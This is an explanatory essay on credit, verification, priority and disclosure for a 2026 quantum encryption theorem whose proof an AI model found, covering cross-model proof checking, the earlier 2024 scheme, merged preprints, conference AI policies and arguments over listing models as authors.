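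Asking another model to check a proof helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to overrate less accurate models when grading them, because they accept errors they would have made themselves. The effect was often stronger between models from the same company.

Some mathematicians therefore have one company's model check another's work. The rules for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) required Claude and OpenAI's Codex to review each other's results without seeing each other's reasoning. Codex also audited the full paper four times and found errors three times. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) treated agreement among AI agents as a reason for further checking, never as proof.

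A proof checker such as Lean avoids shared blind spots because its kernel contains no language model. Checkers can have bugs too, so it helps to use several written by different people. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed three such checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that no human mathematician had checked the proof.

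The July theorem has been checked both by Lean and by Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf. For up to three qubits, the Lyon group's numerical limits also support it without relying on the proof.

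## Who gets credit

Readers can normally assume that the people named on a mathematics paper had the ideas and will answer for mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a group of mathematicians and other scholars published in June, treats credit and responsibility as a single principle. But in July the model supplied the scheme and most of the proof, while Ananth, Sahai and Ragavan took all the responsibility. The people who posed the question and those who had already published much of the scheme also have a claim to credit.

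### The people who posed the question

Broadbent and Lord published the open question in 2019, along with the security game that defined it precisely. Both teams needed that definition to tell a model what to prove. The speaker at the Simons Institute brought the question back to Ragavan's and Sahai's attention in July 2026.

Mathematicians usually cite the people who posed a question, and both July papers cite Broadbent and Lord, as well as Gottesman's earlier work. Neither Ragavan nor Ananth and colleagues mention the talk in their acknowledgements. The omission is small because the problem was well known and several groups were already working on it.

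The custom of crediting a good question with only a citation may be less fair when a model does most of the solving. *From Formulation to Articulation* is partly a survey of AI-assisted results in information theory, and people formulated or chose the question in every case it covers. If models make proofs easier, choosing a good question becomes a larger share of the human work. That could change if models learn to pose good questions themselves.

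### The authors of the earlier scheme

Pierre Botteron, Anne Broadbent, Eric Culf, Ion Nechita, Clément Pellegrini and Denis Rochette wrote the 2024 paper on anticommuting keys. Their names are in alphabetical order, so the short form "Botteron et al." doesn't indicate who contributed most. People have used rather different words to describe how closely the new scheme resembles theirs.

| Who | Description of the new scheme |
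|---|---|
| Ananth and Sahai, first version | "not new" |
| Ragavan, 27 July version | "some similarity" to the earlier one, and later in the introduction "very similar" |
| Scientific American | "essentially the same construction" as the one the model first proposed |
| Ananth and colleagues, merged version | "quite close" |

The old and new schemes encode the bit the same way and differ only in which Pauli operators can be keys. Ragavan points out that the earlier keys all had to anticommute, which limits how many there can be.

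With 20 qubits, attackers can win 57.9% of the time against the 2024 scheme but at most 50.05% of the time against the new one. The 2024 scheme doesn't have strong security, so nobody could have proved that it does.

"Quite close" and "very similar" fit the technical record best. The 2024 authors deserve credit for the encoding, and the July authors for proving that a much larger key set makes it strongly secure. "Not new" understates the change to the keys, and "some similarity" on its own understates how much the July work relies on the 2024 encoding. Scientific American is right about the encoding but wrong to describe the new contribution as a proof that the same construction offers stronger security, because the keys changed.

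The magazine may have been describing an earlier stage of the work, since it refers to what Ananth's system "initially proposed". If that was the anticommuting scheme, the restriction on the keys was dropped later, but it isn't public whether the model or one of the researchers dropped it.

In the merged paper, Ananth and colleagues also derive the scheme from a second published scheme, the parity of BB84 states. That scheme uses the letters X and Z for each qubit, and they call allowing I and Y as well "a very simple tweak". Removing a restriction from the first published scheme or adding these two letters to the second gives the new scheme.

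This helps explain Broadbent's remark to Scientific American about a "silver platter". She is one of the six authors, and her point is fair to everyone who built up that literature. But the 2024 preprint had been public for 21 months without anyone publishing the larger key set with a proof. The Lyon group had also thought of the larger key set, so three groups can claim that idea, though only two of them proved strong security.

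It is not publicly known whether the model drew on the 2024 paper, and Ananth and colleagues do not address this in their statement on AI use. The *Leiden Declaration* warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. It therefore asks mathematicians to actively try to find and credit the sources of a result, and to say so openly if they can't do this satisfactorily. Ananth and Sahai did find the main source, but only because Ananth happened to remember it at the last moment.

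Asking the model for earlier work is an easy precaution. For *Online Transportation via Shifted Geometric Scales* (2026), an algorithms paper, ChatGPT suggested additional references, which the researchers checked for relevance. A model can miss the most important reference, though, so this doesn't replace a search by someone who knows the field.

### Which team was first

Cryptographers usually settle priority by preprint dates, because conference and journal publication comes months or years later. For example, Scientific American writes that Broadbent and her collaborators published their scheme "earlier this year", which is true of the journal version, but the preprint dates from October 2024.

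The arXiv times and ePrint dates for the two July papers conflict. The arXiv times are from Scientific American, and the ePrint dates are from that server's records for the papers by Ragavan and by Ananth and colleagues.

| Server | Ananth and Sahai | Ragavan |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 23 July, 10:35 a.m. Pacific time | 23 July, 1:53 p.m. Pacific time |
| ePrint | Received 24 July, paper 2026/1511 | Received 23 July, paper 2026/1509 |

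Neither order shows who found the proof first. The dates record when the authors uploaded their papers, and neither team has said when its model finished the proof. A three-hour gap may only mean that one team spent longer editing its draft.

In such cases researchers normally call each other's result *concurrent and independent work*. Each side cites the other and gives up any claim to have been the only one to get the result, and others can then cite both. The label depends on the authors' honesty and on whether colleagues find their account plausible, since nobody certifies it.

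The label depends on how the work came about as well as on dates. About a week after the July submissions, two more papers appeared at almost the same time, one from the Lyon group and one by Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf. Ananth and colleagues call the Lyon paper "concurrent" because the group had started work in May, and the other "subsequent" because it built on the July proof.

Ragavan, Ananth and Sahai then removed the question of priority by merging their papers. The joint version lists all three authors, again in alphabetical order. In his July abstract, Ragavan had described his scheme as "to our knowledge, the first" of its kind. The merged paper's abstract contains no such claim, and anyone citing the theorem can now credit all three with one citation.

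Readers can still trace the history. Ragavan's July paper remains on ePrint under its own number, with him as the only author, and Ananth and colleagues cite both original papers in their statement on AI use.

Merging papers can also make a student ineligible for a prize. The Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) conference, which will meet in January 2027, gives its student prize only to papers whose authors are all students. Ragavan's own paper would meet that condition, but the merged paper does not. There is no public sign that he submitted either version to ITCS.

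QIP, an annual conference on quantum information, awards its student prize only if the student authors did a significant majority of the work, including most of the key ideas. The organizers do not say how this rule applies if the key ideas came from a model that the student directed.

### What the papers say about the model

Ragavan credited the model most prominently. At the end of his July abstract, which is visible on the paper's ePrint page, he writes that Sol Ultra discovered the proof while he talked with it at length and that it wrote an early draft. Ananth and Sahai gave the model similar credit in their July paper, according to Scientific American.

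The merged paper's abstract does not mention AI. The statement on AI use, a table and a paragraph, comes after the proof, on page 26. It acknowledges the UCLA harness and OpenAI's prompt but leaves out Ragavan's account of how he steered the agents, so readers have to go back to the statement in his July paper for that.

The table's format comes from the AI+TCS Working Group at the Simons Institute (TCS stands for theoretical computer science), according to *FPT iff PTIME for Homomorphism Problems on Sparse-Incidence and Bounded-Independence Patterns* (2026), a complexity theory paper that has the same table. The group recommends the format, and no conference appears to require it. Here are the answers from the merged paper and two others that use the same list of activities.

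| Activity | Ananth and colleagues | *Online Transportation* | *FPT iff PTIME* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the research question | No | No | No |
| Coming up with the approach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing and exposition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking for bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other supporting tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns are identical, although the models contributed in different ways. For *Online Transportation*, the researchers suggested improving an existing method and suspected which step could change. ChatGPT then proposed minimizing a second quantity at the same time. In the July work, the model proposed both the encryption scheme and the proof. A yes-or-no table makes papers easy to compare, but it can hide this kind of difference unless a detailed statement accompanies it.

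*Online Transportation* explains that a "yes" for any of the first four activities requires the AI to have contributed as much as a human co-author would, while a "yes" for the last two requires only a substantial contribution. Ananth and colleagues do not print these thresholds. If they applied them, their table means that the model did a co-author's share of the approach, the proof and the writing.

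The ITCS conference asks for a statement at the end of the paper that names the AI tool and the sections it materially affected, and provides a short template. Ragavan's statement already contains much more than this.

QIP asks authors to describe any substantive AI contribution in a private field of the submission form, and only encourages them to add a statement to the public paper. Reviewers don't see the private answer, but some other people do, including the chair of the program committee and the chair for the paper's topic. For a cryptography paper in 2027, these chairs are Omar Fawzi of the Lyon group and Andrea Coladangelo, who both know the July proof well.

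*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) lists the theory conferences SODA, CAV and LICS as having no policy on AI disclosure in 2026. A team that has to describe its use of a model in detail at one conference might therefore not have to mention it at another.

### The rules on authorship

Most institutions that matter to these researchers do not let a model be an author. ITCS accepts only human authors, a rule it took from FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science. QIP has the same rule and also requires authors to be able to understand and defend every result in their paper. It does not count the use of AI for or against a submission.

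The *Leiden Declaration* also asks mathematicians to reserve credit and responsibility for people. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and says the outcome most important to avoid is researchers using AI secretly for fear of criticism. QIP's neutral attitude should help prevent this, because authors lose nothing by disclosing their use of AI.

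The preprint server arXiv told researchers in January 2023 not to list AI language tools as authors. In May 2026 it added a one-year ban for careless use of AI, which a TechCrunch headline described as a ban for authors who "let AI do all the work" (Ha, 2026). The model found the proof and wrote the first drafts of the July papers, but both teams say that they checked the proofs and revised the text.

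Cryptographers also have their own organization, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs ePrint. In 2025, its board discussed AI-generated submissions to the archive, the need for a formal policy, and ePrint's practice of blocking automated crawlers. One member had complained that blocking crawlers keeps the field's most authoritative papers out of models' training data. Others on the board worried that researchers had never agreed to such use of their work. The July case supports both sides, because a model trained on the literature can solve problems in it, but its output may not credit the researchers whose ideas it used.

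The organizers of Asiacrypt, one of the association's main conferences, adapted their *Policy on use of AI tools by authors* from the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. Under the policy, researchers are responsible for everything in their paper, including what a computer generated.

The ACM has since stopped expecting authors to report every use of a language model, but they still have to describe how they used AI in the research itself, according to the updated policy quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. Under this policy, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai would have to disclose that a model found their proof, but not that it wrote the first draft.

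Papers from AI companies can be credited to the company rather than to individuals. The bibliography of *FPT iff PTIME* lists OpenAI and Anthropic each as author of a preprint from October 2026. Each company had posted its preprint in its own online code repository, where it can set its own rules on authorship.

OpenAI has also made a proposal on authorship. The mathematician Michael Harris, who belonged to the working group behind the *Leiden Declaration*, objected to it in *Quick clarification on authorship*, published in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. He argues that the proposal contradicts both the declaration and the ACM's official policy, which matters because OpenAI also claims results in theoretical computer science.

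### The case for and against crediting a model

The best argument for crediting the model is accuracy. By the teams' own account, it came up with the construction and the proof. If a student had done the same, leaving the student's name off the paper would be misconduct. Readers who see three human names may also overestimate what those people did, especially if the statement on AI use is on page 26.

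Software developers already give this kind of credit. On the Lean community (2026) forum in January, one participant recommended marking AI systems as co-authors of the changes they make to code, and noted that Claude can do this automatically. Pietro Monticone replied that he was also adding Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, as a co-author. Later developers can use such a label to see where a piece of code came from. But the boundary between AI-generated and human-written code is unclear. In the same discussion, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether code counted as AI-generated or as his own if he had pasted in parts of Claude's answers.

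The usual argument against listing an AI model as an author is that authors must answer for their work, and a model can't defend the proof at a conference, lose its reputation if the proof is wrong or promise to correct a mistake. This is a good reason to require at least one human author, but it doesn't fully settle who else may be listed, because journals sometimes publish papers with an author who has died and can't answer for the work either. Unlike a model, though, that author once chose to do the work and could be proud of it or embarrassed by it.

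Another objection to listing Sol Ultra as an author is that credit is also a reward. Researchers need it to get jobs, grants and students, but a model has no use for these. The benefit would go to OpenAI, which sells the model. The working group behind the *Leiden Declaration* worries about companies using mathematics as advertising, and putting a product's name above a theorem would be effective advertising.

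OpenAI has a real but limited claim to credit. It built the model and wrote a prompt that Ananth and Sahai drew on, but nobody has reported that its staff worked on the encryption problem. Makers of scientific instruments contribute to discoveries in a similar way, and researchers name the instrument without listing its manufacturer as an author. Unlike an instrument, the model proposed the ideas, though some of them may have come from the papers it learned from. If it took the encoding from the 2024 paper, crediting the model for the scheme would shift credit from Botteron, Broadbent and their co-authors to OpenAI.

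The developers of the UCLA harness are in a similar position. Ananth and colleagues say they based their harness ideas partly on it, and their citation lists all 14 contributors, with the eight students first and the six principal investigators, including Sahai and Terence Tao, last. The students are cited for a tool that helped produce the theorem, while Sahai is also an author of the theorem. This seems reasonable if the students took no part in the encryption work, and nothing in the public record suggests they did.

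A paper can credit a model without making it an author by stating in detail what the model did. The ACM already recommends a similar statement for people who contributed too little to be authors. It names them at the end of the paper and describes their roles, preferably in terms from a standard list called CRediT. A model that found the proof should be credited in the abstract instead, where every reader will see it. Ragavan did this with a sentence in his July abstract, and as the only author he remained accountable for the result.
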